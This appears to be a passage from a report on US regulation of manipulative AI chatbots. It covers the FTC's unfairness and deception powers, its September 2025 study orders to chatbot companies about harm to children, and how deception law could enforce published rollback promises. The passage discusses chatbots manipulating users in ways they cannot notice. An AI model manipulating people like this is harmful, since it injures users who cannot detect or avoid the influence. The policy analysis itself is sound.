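The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has broader power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, without a law specific to AI. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Manipulation fits the second condition well, since people can hardly avoid an influence they don't notice. The FTC would find it harder to show how much injury a model had caused and to weigh it against the help that other users received.

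In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they handle the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It asked, among other things, how the companies test for harm before release, monitor it afterwards and make money from users' engagement. The orders were for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

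The FTC's power over deception could matter more for decision rules. The agency has often acted against companies that broke published privacy promises. If a chatbot company promised customers it would withdraw any version found to manipulate them, then secretly kept one in use, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. That would give a published rollback rule some legal force in the United States.
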